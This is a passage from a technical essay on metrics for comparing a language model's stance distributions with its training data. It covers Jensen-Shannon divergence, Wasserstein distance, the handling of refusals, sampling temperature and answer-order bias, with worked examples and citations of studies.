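Dividing by the midpoint share m(s) gives more weight to changes in rare stances. In the second row, the opposing share contributes seven times as much as the supporting share, although both changed by 5 points. The sum is a form of the chi-squared distance, which statisticians use to compare observed counts with expected ones. *A new metric for probability distributions* (Endres and Schindelin, 2003) introduced a metric closely related to JSD and noted that the square root of the chi-squared distance approximates that metric.

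The two measures can differ by a lot. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) gives lower and upper limits for JSD in terms of a variation distance without the factor of a half. With the half put back, the limits are

½ TV² ≤ JSD ≤ TV ln 2 (in nats).

At a total variation of 0.20, JSD can therefore range from 0.020 to 0.139. Models A and B are near the bottom of that range. The distributions (0.80, 0.20, 0) and (0.80, 0, 0.20) are at the top, since each includes a stance that the other lacks.

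Whether this extra weight is useful depends on why someone is measuring. If 1% of a dataset's responses defend political violence and 6% of the model's do, most people would consider that more urgent than a rise from 50% to 55% in support for an ordinary policy. The same is true when fine-tuning has eliminated a minority position. JSD is the better summary for these purposes, although an evaluator who already knows which stance matters would do better to report its share directly.

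JSD's weight on rare stances is a drawback when their measured shares are mostly classification error. The invented classifier in the previous section labels 5% of neutral responses as opposing. If half of a dataset is neutral and none of it opposes, that classifier will record 2.5% opposition. A model whose plainer responses cause no such errors will then seem to have lost a stance that the dataset never contained. Good average accuracy does little to prevent this problem. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025) had language models label kinds of solidarity with migrants. The strongest models scored about as well as human annotators on individual texts, yet their raw labels overstated solidarity based on group membership. A statistical correction brought the trends closer to the human labels. It helped most with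 the fine-grained categories, which necessarily have smaller shares than the broad ones. Small samples also call for caution with JSD because they inflate its measured value.

### Divergence, distance or similarity

JSD is not a true metric because it violates the triangle inequality, which requires that the direct distance between two points never be longer than a detour through a third. Its square root, usually called the Jensen-Shannon distance, satisfies the inequality and is a true metric. This difference affects any claim about how far fine-tuning moved a model toward its data.

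Imagine a base model that always opposes, a dataset that always supports, and a fine-tuned model that does each half the time.

| | Distance before | Distance after | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| JSD (nats) | 0.693 | 0.216 | 69% |
| Square root of JSD | 0.833 | 0.465 | 44% |

By JSD, the model started 0.693 from the training data, has moved 0.216 from its starting point, and is still 0.216 from the data. The two smaller values add up to much less than 0.693. For the same shares, JSD would show that training closed more than two-thirds of the gap, while its square root would show less than half.

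Papers and software disagree on whether "Jensen-Shannon distance" means the divergence or its square root. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) defines it as the square root, with logarithms to base 2, so that it runs from 0 to 1. *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022) uses the name for the formula without the root. (It also prints the ratio inside the KL divergence upside down, which taken literally would make every distance negative.) The Python library SciPy returns the square root and uses natural logarithms unless the user chooses another base. The function in dit returns the divergence. A user of another package complained on GitHub that its Jensen-Shannon "distance" was really the divergence, after noticing that SciPy returned the square root of that value.

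Some evaluators also subtract the result from 1 to get a similarity score, where higher is better. The match between the dataset and model A can then appear in print as any of eight numbers:

| | JSD | √JSD | 1 − JSD | 1 − √JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural logarithms | 0.027 | 0.164 | 0.973 | 0.836 |
| Base 2 | 0.039 | 0.198 | 0.961 | 0.802 |

A similarity of 0.97 sounds excellent, while 0.80 sounds less impressive. Using natural logarithms makes the match look especially close, because 1 − JSD is then at least 0.307 even when the model and the dataset have no stance in common.

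Leaving the measure open also makes thresholds ambiguous. Wang and Xia (2026), in *Stability of In-Context Learning*, study how much a model's answers depend on which examples are in its prompt. They call the answers stable if two random sets of examples give output distributions within a tolerance τ of each other with high probability, and they allow the divergence to be total variation, KL or Jensen-Shannon. That is fine for a general definition, but a value of τ can't be interpreted until someone chooses the divergence. With a tolerance of 0.05, model A would pass by JSD but fail by total variation and KL.

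A paper can fix this in one sentence by stating the base of the logarithm and whether it takes the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Reporting the stance shares is even better, because readers can then compute whichever measure they like.

### Do the measures agree in practice?

One study suggests that the choice hardly matters. Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025), in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, tested whether a model that imitates an online community would react to an unfamiliar event as that community did. They used Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers for the Bucha massacre and the bombing of the Mariupol theatre, and American conservatives and liberals for the 2024 Harris-Trump debate.

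They gave models a community's outlook either by fine-tuning on posts from before the event or by an instruction in the prompt, such as telling the model that it was a Russian military blogger. Then they suppressed the model's information about the event by switching off the parts of the network most associated with it. The models responded to descriptions of the event, and a classifier sorted the responses by how they dealt with doubtful evidence. For the Russian bloggers, the categories included treating the reports as staged and pointing to the lack of official proof. Finally, they computed the JSD between the shares of responses in each category and the corresponding shares in the community's real posts about the event. Since those posts were not in the training data, the experiment measures generalisation more than fidelity, but the JSD compares the distributions in the same way.

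Across the six combinations of event and community, fine-tuned models scored 0.09 to 0.13, and models with only an instruction in the prompt scored 0.08 to 0.16. Models imitating the opposing community scored 0.21 to 0.34, and models with no community scored 0.35 to 0.51.

To check whether these results depended on JSD, Gerard and colleagues computed other measures for 15 pairs of conditions and correlated them. JSD correlated at 0.968 with total variation, 0.951 with cosine distance and 0.999 with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the shares. The lowest correlation between any two measures was 0.944. They conclude that their findings would be nearly identical with any of these measures.

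For their main finding this is convincing, because the gap between the matching models and the others is large by any measure. It doesn't follow that the measures are interchangeable for judging one model. Correlation ignores scale, so it would be just as high if one measure were always ten times the other. And when some conditions are close to the target and others far away, that contrast alone produces a high correlation, whatever happens among the close ones. Here are four models compared with the dataset in the running example, three of them new:

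| Model | Distribution | Total variation | JSD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) | 0.20 | 0.027 |
| D | (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) | 0.18 | 0.049 |
| E | (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.204 |
| F | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.70 | 0.282 |

The last two columns have a correlation of 0.99, but they rank A and D in opposite orders. D is the best match by total variation, but by JSD it is nearly twice as far from the dataset as A because it has almost lost the opposing stance. The 15 pairs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Six conditions form exactly 15 pairs, so each condition probably appears in five of them.

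The study also illustrates the naming problem. Gerard and colleagues say that their measure runs from 0 to 1, which suggests base 2, but they don't give the base or say whether they took a square root. Two results suggest that they did. When they tuned the prompt's instruction, they found KL divergences below 0.15 from the human-labelled shares for Bucha and Mariupol. JSD can never exceed half of the KL divergence in the same units, so it should have been below 0.075, or below 0.11 if they measured KL in nats and JSD in bits. They report values of 0.12 to 0.16 for those models and events, which would fit a square root. The correlation of 0.999 also suggests a square root, because for small differences the Hellinger distance is nearly equal to the square root of JSD in nats. Neither result is proof, and the KL figures may come from an earlier set of responses, before the researchers suppressed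 the models' knowledge.

Comparing results across papers requires knowing whether each figure is a Jensen-Shannon divergence or its square root. A typical value for the other paper's fine-tuned models is 0.11. If that is a divergence in bits, model A, at 0.039, is much closer to its dataset than those models are to their communities. If it is a square root, the comparable figure for model A is 0.198, and model A is the worse match.

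## Wasserstein distance for ordered stances

Total variation and JSD give models A and B the same score because neither metric accounts for the order of the stances, with neutral between support and oppose. The Wasserstein distance takes this order into account. If each distribution is a row of piles of earth, with one pile for each stance, the distance is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves. Many papers therefore call it the earth mover's distance.

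To turn model A's distribution into the dataset's, we move 0.20 of the probability one step, from neutral to support, which gives 0.20 × 1 = 0.20. For model B, we move 0.20 two steps, from oppose to support, which gives 0.20 × 2 = 0.40. The highest possible value on this scale is 2, for a model that always opposes and a dataset that always supports. Dividing by 2 gives a distance of 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B, so B is now the worse match.

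### The formula

Finding the cheapest moves by inspection gets hard on longer scales, but there is a shortcut for options on a line. Let the k options have positions x₁ < x₂ < … < xₖ, and let Pᵢ and Qᵢ be the cumulative shares, meaning the total share of the first i options in the dataset and in the model. If Pᵢ and Qᵢ differ by 0.20, then at least 0.20 of the probability has to cross the gap between option i and the next one, whatever moves we choose. The cheapest plan moves exactly that much across each gap, so

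W(p, q) = Σ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|, summed from i = 1 to k − 1.

| | Support | Support + neutral | Sum of differences | Divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 0.60 | 0.80 | | |
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If neighbouring options are one unit apart, the largest possible distance is k − 1, so dividing by k − 1 puts every question on a scale from 0 to 1. Some papers report the distance without this division. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a ten-point survey scale and adds up the nine differences, so a normalised distance of 0.10 would appear there as 0.9. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) report a distance of 11.5 for Claude Opus 5 on a set of economic games where players' choices run from 0 to 100, which would be 0.115 after normalisation. Normalisation matters most when an evaluator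 averages over questions with different numbers of options, because otherwise the longest scales dominate the average.

### OpinionQA and its successors

Much of the current practice goes back to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023). They built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, and compared the answer probabilities of nine models with the answers of Americans. They used the Wasserstein distance because it accounts for the order of the options. If everybody answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is less wrong than one that always answers "not at all", but total variation and KL score them the same. They numbered the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, divided the distance by the number of options minus one, and subtracted the result from 1 to get a similarity.

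They made an exception for hedging options at the end of the list. If the answers are "very good", "very bad" and "neither", they get the positions 1, 2 and 1.5. This is sensible, but it makes the scale one unit long, while the published formula divides by 3 − 1 = 2, so the distance can never exceed 0.5. Models A and B would score 0.05 and 0.10 on such a question. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) avoids the problem by dividing by the actual length of the scale. At least 84 of the 158 gender-related OpinionQA questions it uses have a neutral option at 1.5.

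Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, added two reference values for the average distance from the survey answers on OpinionQA. The distance was 0.178 when every option had the same probability and 0.031 when they resampled the human respondents. Their fine-tuned models fell between the two. The lower value isn't 0 because random samples differ even when they come from the same people. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (2026) examines the resulting upward bias in the distance.

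In the running example, a model that gives each stance a third of its probability has a surprisingly low distance of 0.20, the same as model B, and would get a similarity of 0.80 without having learned anything. This may explain an odd result in the original OpinionQA study. The smallest model, ada, had a similarity of 0.79 to 0.82 with each of five ideological groups, while the much larger text-davinci-003 had only 0.66 to 0.72. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, which produces a large distance whenever people disagree. So ada may have scored well because its answers were spread out, not because it had learned more about public opinion.

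### Is neutral halfway?

So far, neutral has been exactly halfway between support and oppose. More generally, if support is at 0, oppose is at 1 and neutral is at some point t from 0 to 1, Model A's distance is 0.20t and Model B's is 0.20t + 0.20(1 − t) = 0.20. A is therefore closer to the dataset than B unless neutral coincides with oppose (t = 1), in which case they tie.

Other comparisons depend more on where neutral is placed. A model with the distribution (0.48, 0.20, 0.32) has moved 12 points from support to oppose, so its distance is 0.12 wherever neutral lies. A's distance is 0.10 with neutral halfway, which makes A the better match, but it rises to 0.15 with neutral at 0.75, which makes the other model better. The ranking changes at t = 0.60.

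A model's distance is a weighted sum of its cumulative differences from the dataset, and the spacing sets only the weights. If one model's cumulative share is at least as close to the dataset's as another model's at every gap, no choice of spacing can make it the worse match. A's differences are 0.20 and 0, and B's are 0.20 and 0.20, so A is never a worse match than B. The model that moved 12 points has differences of 0.12 and 0.12, which are smaller than A's at one gap and larger at the other, so which of those two is closer depends on the spacing.

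Equal spacing is also doubtful on many survey scales. One OpinionQA question, which Jo uses as an example, asks how much priority the government should give to spending more on education. The options are "a top priority", "an important, but not a top priority", "a lower priority" and "should not be done", at positions 1 to 4. Moving from "a lower priority" to "should not be done" means giving up support for the policy altogether, but it counts as the same distance as moving from the first option to the second. Nobody knows the correct spacing, but an evaluator can try a few plausible ones and check whether the conclusion changes.

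### Options that have no order

Some sets of options have no natural order. Merzlyakova and colleagues judge that only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets are clearly ordered. One question asks what is better for a woman who wants to reach a top position in business: having children early in her career, waiting until she is established, or not having children. The dataset codes these as 1, 2 and 3, so under Wasserstein distance a model that answers "no children" where people answer "early" is twice as wrong as one that answers "wait", which is hard to justify.

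Their results also show that the choice of distance can reverse a ranking of real models. When the models answered in free text, Mistral (7 billion parameters) was closer to the survey than Llama (8 billion) by Wasserstein distance, at 0.249 against 0.272, but further away by the square root of JSD, at 0.508 against 0.475. The order of the options may explain the reversal, but refusals could also have contributed, because the researchers left them out of the Wasserstein distance and included them in the JSD. Without an instruction to explain its reasoning, Mistral gave 116 answers that counted as refusals, compared with 41 for Llama, out of 1,580 each.

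### Refusals, "don't know" and off-topic answers

A refusal has no obvious place between support and oppose. The simplest treatment is to put it at the midpoint, as a classifier does when it labels refusals neutral. Santurkar and colleagues instead left refusals off the scale, rescaled the shares of the other answers to add up to 1, and compared refusal rates separately.

These two treatments can produce opposite rankings. Suppose the dataset in the running example contains no refusals, and half of model A's neutral answers are refusals. A new model G refuses 60% of the time but otherwise answers in exactly the dataset's proportions.

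| | Support | Balanced | Oppose | Refusal | Distance, refusal at midpoint | Distance, refusal left off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | | |
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Model G | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 |

G is the worst match if refusals are placed at the midpoint of the scale and a perfect match if they are left off. Both results are misleading. The midpoint makes G look moderate, although it never softens its position when it answers. Leaving refusals off hides that it mostly doesn't answer. The problem also arises with real models. In the OpinionQA study, j1-grande gave refusal an average probability of 21%, whereas 1.5% of people refused, and its similarity scores don't reflect this difference.

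It is therefore best to leave refusals off the scale and always print the refusal rates next to the distance. G would then have a distance of 0 and a refusal rate 60 points too high, which describes the model accurately.

An evaluator who must report a single number can give refusal a fixed distance from every stance. The shortcut with cumulative shares then no longer works, but the general definition of the Wasserstein distance, which *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) uses, allows any table of distances between options. The fixed distance has to be at least half the length of the scale, since otherwise the route from support to oppose through refusal would be shorter than the direct one. At exactly half, A scores 0.10, B 0.20 and G 0.30. At the full length, A and B tie at 0.20 and G scores 0.60. By choosing this distance, the evaluator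 decides how bad an unwanted refusal is compared with a reversed opinion, and should state the value.

A "don't know" response that weighs the evidence and finds it inconclusive takes a middle position and belongs on the scale, while one that says the model has no opinions is closer to a refusal. Off-topic answers have no distance from any stance, so an evaluator should count them separately as well. Existing labels don't always separate these cases. In the free-text answers that Merzlyakova and colleagues collected, the "refused" category contained explicit refusals, answers that didn't match the question, and answers such as "neither" to questions without that option. Leaving out the whole category also removes some neutral answers.

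### Different errors at the same distance

Four quite different models can be equally far from the dataset. In this table, support is at 0, neutral at 0.5 and oppose at 1. The dataset's mean position is 0.30 and its standard deviation is 0.40.

| | Distribution | Wasserstein distance | Model's mean minus dataset's | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.37 |
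| More supportive model | (0.80, 0, 0.20) | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| Centrist model | (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Polarised model | (0.70, 0, 0.30) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.46 |

The centrist model turns half of the dataset's opposition and some of its support into neutral answers, while the polarised model never gives a neutral answer. Someone who saw only the distances would think all four models had the same fault.

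The signed difference in means is worth reporting because it gives the direction of the error, and it takes no extra work. It is the same sum as the Wasserstein distance without the absolute value signs:

mean(q) − mean(p) = Σ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)(Pᵢ − Qᵢ).

The size of the difference in means can therefore never exceed the distance. If the two are equal, as for model A, all the probability moved in the same direction. If the difference is close to 0 but the distance isn't, movements in opposite directions have cancelled out.

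The difference in means can't replace the Wasserstein distance. Merzlyakova and colleagues asked Gemma, a 12-billion-parameter model, to rate its agreement with statements about men and women when the context didn't settle whether they were true. Its average bias was only −0.1 on a scale from −100 to 100, even though 24.4% of its ratings strongly agreed with a stereotype, because equally extreme ratings in the other direction cancelled them.

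The standard deviation distinguishes the centrist model from the polarised one, and recent comparisons of models with people suggest that the error is often in the standard deviation. Huang and colleagues had models predict people's successive answers to a personality questionnaire. Claude Opus 5 and Centaur-70B, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, both had a distance of 0.48. Averaged over nine tasks, however, Claude Opus 5 was closer to the human mean, with an error of 0.26 human standard deviations compared with Centaur's 0.38. But it had only 53% of the human spread, while Centaur had 93%. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports differences in the mean and standard deviation alongside the distance, but gives a sign only for the standard deviation. Readers can therefore see whether a model makes people look too similar,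 but not whether its mean is too high or too low.

The mean and standard deviation together determine all the shares when there are three stances at fixed positions, but not when the scale is longer. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) uses a version of the Wasserstein distance based on the squares of the distances moved, which splits exactly into parts for the mean, the spread and the remaining shape. In three collections of survey and experimental data, shape typically accounted for about 30% of the squared distance between people and models. An evaluator using a long scale should therefore also report the shares themselves.

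### Which distance to use

The choice of distance should depend on the type of label. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) points out that total variation is the Wasserstein distance when all categories are a distance of 1 apart, so it is the natural choice when no two categories are closer together than any others. Jo follows this logic, using the Wasserstein distance for OpinionQA and total variation for questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where answers such as "magazines" and "newspapers" have no positions on a scale.

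*Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) applies a similar rule to voters' characteristics, using the Wasserstein distance for age and income and the Jensen-Shannon distance for gender and education. Education levels could equally be treated as ordered, so applying the rule takes some judgement. It is better to choose the distance before computing any results, because an evaluator who tries several can usually find one that favours a particular model.

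| Type of label | What to report |
|---|---|
| Two stances | The difference in one share, which equals both total variation and the normalised Wasserstein distance |
| Categories without an order, such as reasons for a position | Total variation, or JSD if losing a rare category matters most |
| Ordered stances | Wasserstein distance divided by the length of the scale, with the signed difference in means |
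| Ordered stances with uncertain spacing | The same, for several spacings |
| Ordered stances plus refusals or off-topic answers | Wasserstein distance for the ordered stances, with the rates of the other answers next to it |
| Order itself in doubt | Total variation or JSD |

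## Sampled text and answer probabilities

The last two sections took the model's stance distribution as given. A readout is a method for measuring that distribution. An evaluator can sample text from the model and label the stance in each sample, or read the probabilities the model assigns to a list of possible answers. These two readouts can produce quite different distributions for the same model.

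### How each readout works

Reading a model through sampled text takes four steps:

1. Write prompts, ideally in the form that the prompts in the fine-tuning data have.
2. Choose a temperature and a length limit, and draw several responses to each prompt.
3. Have a stance classifier label each response.
4. Average the labels over the responses to each prompt, and then over the prompts.

This is how Bhatia and colleagues measured their models, at a temperature of 0.7.

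To measure answer probabilities, the evaluator gives the model a question with lettered options, such as A for support, B for neutral and C for oppose, and asks for one letter. The evaluator then reads the probability of each letter as the next token and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, as Bhatia and colleagues did with GPT-4o's labels. This method needs no classifier and only one run of the model per prompt. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, call it the canonical method, but in their test with a biased coin, the probabilities didn't match the coin's bias even when it was stated in the prompt.

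Commercial services often return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, perhaps 20, so an answer option may be missing from the list. Santurkar and colleagues gave a missing option the smallest probability on the list or the total probability not on the list, whichever was lower. This is an upper bound, because the option's true probability can't exceed either number. An answer may also consist of several tokens, whose probabilities the evaluator has to multiply. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) does this for two-digit numbers. It counts "2" as an answer only if the response ends there, since otherwise the probability of "2" would include that of "20".

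### When the two must agree

Suppose both readouts use the same prompt, every possible response is a single option letter, and the software samples at temperature 1 without discarding any tokens. The chance of sampling A then equals the probability the evaluator would have read for A. As the number of samples grows, each option's share of the responses approaches its probability.

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, compared answer probabilities with sampled answers in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models to answer survey questions as members of various national groups would, and sampled 100 answers at temperature 1. The similarity between the two readouts, 1 minus the JSD, had a mean of 0.980 and a median of 0.996. The median is 0.004 below a perfect match, which is about the error from drawing only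 100 answers to a four-option question. They rightly limit their conclusion to questions with fixed options, because the test left out almost everything that makes the two readouts differ.

### Temperature

Dividing the scores by a temperature T before the softmax has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

q_T(s) = q(s)^(1/T) / Σ q(u)^(1/T), where the sum runs over all stances u.

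A model that has learned the running example exactly and answers with one token has answer probabilities of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and divides by the total. Since 0.6^(1/0.7) is 0.482 and 0.2^(1/0.7) is 0.100, the total is 0.683 and the sampled answers have probabilities of about (0.71, 0.15, 0.15). Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is the limit as the temperature goes to 0.

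| Temperature | Measured distribution | Total variation from the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 0 |
| 0.7 | (0.71, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | (0.76, 0.12, 0.12) | 0.16 |
| 0 (greedy) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.40 |

The model is the same in every row. A low temperature can also hide an error. For example, a model with the distribution (0.52, 0.24, 0.24) gives support 8 percentage points too little probability, but at a temperature of 0.7 it appears to match the dataset perfectly.

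Temperature distorts only the variation between responses to the same prompt. A model that has learned the second nuclear-power dataset from the first section, where the prompt fully determines the stance, gives the same stances at any temperature. Most prompts fall between these extremes, so the error in a topic's overall share is usually smaller than the table suggests, but it doesn't average out. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites an example by Miller in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the expected score on true/false questions from 2/3 to 3/4.

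The right temperature depends on the question. The SFT loss uses the model's probabilities at temperature 1, so that setting shows what the model learned from its data. Finding out what users will read requires the temperature used in the finished product.

Many programs also discard unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose a model has learned exactly the right distribution, with probabilities of 0.55 for "support", 0.40 for "neutral" and 0.05 for "oppose". With p set to 0.9, its sampled answers will never be "oppose", because the probabilities of "support" and "neutral" add up to 0.95.

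### Why the calculation is only a rough guide for long text

For single-token answers, the evaluator can undo the effect of temperature by raising the measured shares to the power T and rescaling. This doesn't work for long text, because temperature acts on tokens, not on stances. A stance's probability is spread over many different wordings, and a low temperature favours the most common wording.

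Suppose a model's first phrase always settles the stance. It has six supportive openings and two opposing ones, each with probability 0.10, and one neutral opening with probability 0.20. If we treat each opening as a single token, sampling at temperature 1 gives 60% support, 20% neutral and 20% opposition. At temperature 0.7, the split is 56% support, 25% neutral and 19% opposition, so support falls, whereas the single-token formula predicts a rise. Greedy decoding always gives a neutral answer because the neutral opening is the most likely.

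A similar effect may occur with refusals, which tend to start with the same few words. If so, sampling at temperature 0.7 would raise the shares of neutral responses in experiments like those of Bhatia and colleagues. An evaluator can easily test for this by repeating the measurement at temperature 1.

### Letters instead of sentences

The SFT loss only covers responses in the dataset's format. If the dataset consists of conversational answers, it has no examples of a single letter after a list of options, so even a perfect fit to the data would leave the letters' probabilities undetermined. The model may carry its stances over from one format to the other, but this would be generalisation, and claiming it requires evidence. Jo's model was trained on survey shares, so the multiple-choice format was the natural one for it.

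A fine-tuned model's written explanation can contradict its rating. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* measured fine-tuned models' political positions with one-token ratings from 0 to 9, then asked the models to explain some of them. After a rating of 1 for supporting gay marriage, one explanation was "My response should have been a 9", another called marriage equality a basic human right, and a third defended the low rating. The paper mostly examined ratings far from the original model's, so it doesn't show how often models would contradict more typical ratings.

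The list of options can also leave out a stance. Didenko and colleagues mention a spot check of CDEval, a benchmark in which models choose between two courses of action. When GPT-4 answered in free text instead, five of six responses were balanced. A two-option question would record all five as taking a side.

### The order of the options

Models are often biased towards certain letters or positions, regardless of what the options say. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found a substantial bias towards the letter A in all the models it tested, even when the position of "A" was randomised. The bias differs between models. Didenko and colleagues quote results from Zheng and colleagues (2024) on 1,000 questions whose correct answers were split equally among the letters. LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, whereas GPT-3.5-Turbo chose C most often,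 at 32.3%.

Fine-tuning can reverse such a preference. In *JBBQ* (2024), a Japanese test of social bias, the model LLMJP chose the first of three options 73.4% of the time. Its instruction-tuned version chose the first option 0.3% of the time and the third 78.8% of the time. If "support" were always listed first and "oppose" third, a change like this would look like a switch from support to opposition.

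The usual remedy is to rotate the options so that each stance appears once at every letter, and to average the results by stance. Suppose a model has learned (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), but a preference for A doubles the weight of whatever stands there:

| Options A, B, C | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, neutral, oppose | 0.750 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Oppose, support, neutral | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
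| Neutral, oppose, support | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Average | 0.583 | 0.208 | 0.208 |

Any single order is off by 13 to 15 points of total variation, but the average across orders is off by less than 2. With three stances, averaging one order with its reverse isn't enough, because neutral is option B in both. That average is (0.625, 0.146, 0.229), which is 5 points too low on neutral.

Rotation can hide a model's preference for a position, however. A model that always chose A, regardless of content, would get a third for each stance, which looks like a considered division of opinion. Reporting the results for each order separately reveals the preference.

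In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) give a more systematic way to detect position bias. They ask each question once per rotation of its answer options and record two measures. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes, and the positional skew is how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters. The product of the two is exactly the standard deviation of the letters' overall shares. If the model chooses the same option throughout a full rotation, that option appears once at each letter, so the question adds equally to every letter's share. All the unevenness must therefore come from the questions that flip.

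Ok and colleagues tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks and found that the common remedies affect different factors. Dividing each letter's probability by an estimate of the model's general preference for that letter mainly reduced the skew and left almost as many flips as before. Multiplying each option's probabilities under an order and its reversal, then choosing the option with the largest product, removed about a third of the flips. The second method suits tests with correct answers, but the products are not a stance distribution. Even with no order bias, multiplying (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) by itself and rescaling gives (0.82, 0.09, 0.09). An evaluator would have to take the square root of each product before rescaling.

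In the same tests, flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. These benchmarks have correct answers, but if the pattern also holds for contested questions, option order will most affect models that faithfully reproduce a divided dataset, because they will often give two options similar probabilities.

### First tokens and written answers

Even if the order of the options has no effect, the most likely letter may not be the answer the model writes. An instruction-tuned model (one fine-tuned to follow requests) may begin with "Sure" or with a refusal, and the letters then share the remaining probability at the first token. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is the original study of this mismatch in opinion questions. It tested six such models on 414 questions from OpinionQA, each in ten random orders, and compared the most likely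 letter at the first token with the option chosen in the written answer. A classifier that was right on 99% of test responses labelled the written answers.

For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the most likely first token and the written answer differed in up to 66.2% of cases. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the lowest mismatch was 13.3%. Refusals explain much of the mismatch, since the smallest Llama refused up to 51.4% of the time, but considerable mismatch remained when they were excluded. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six cases. Showing them an example that ended in "Answer: C" backfired. The largest Llama's most likely first token was then C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

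Wang and colleagues also found that, for five of the six models, written answers varied less when they shuffled the options. They take this as a sign of robustness, but a model that refuses half the time will seem consistent partly because its refusals don't depend on the order of the options.

Newer models have similar problems. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, simulated 32 million survey answers with ten models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, using eight readouts. They changed the order of the options and whether the options had letters, and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, first-token probabilities scored 0.27. Letting the model write freely and then classify its own answer scored 0.76, but forcing it to output one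 of the options scored 0.74, so the free text added little.

Ahnert and colleagues advise against using answer probabilities to simulate surveys. They judged methods by agreement with human respondents rather than fidelity to the training data, so their advice doesn't carry over directly. The low kappa is a problem for any use, though, because a readout that changes with the question's layout can't accurately measure what the model learned.

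These results are compatible with those of Jian and colleagues, who found close agreement between probabilities and samples. Jian and colleagues compared two ways of getting a choice from a fixed list, whereas Wang and colleagues let the model write and checked which answer it reached. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that reading probabilities made sense for earlier models, which followed instructions too poorly to give usable written answers. The same argument applies to base models today. Fine-tuning can therefore change how well the readout works, as well as the stances themselves.

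### What rescaling hides

Suppose the letters A, B and C have probabilities of 0.006, 0.002 and 0.002, and the other 0.99 belongs to the first words of a refusal. Rescaling the three letter probabilities to sum to 1 gives (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), which matches the dataset perfectly even though the model almost never answers.

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) argues that even when the total is small, the rescaled numbers are still the correct probabilities given that the model answers with one of the letters. That is true, but they describe only 1% of the model's behaviour. As with refusal rates, the remedy is to report the total next to the distribution. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* calls the total among the returned tokens "coverage" and excludes results below 0.90 from analyses that need the whole distribution. *Implicit Probabilistic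 Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the discarded probability was consistently very low in scenarios such as rolling a die, but contested topics are a harder case because they provoke refusals.

Some methods divide the probability that falls outside the answer options equally among them. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, mixes in a uniform distribution, which gets more weight when the options receive less probability. This treats a non-answer as a guess, which is reasonable on an economics test, but on a question of stance it would make the refusing model above look evenly divided between support, neutral and oppose.

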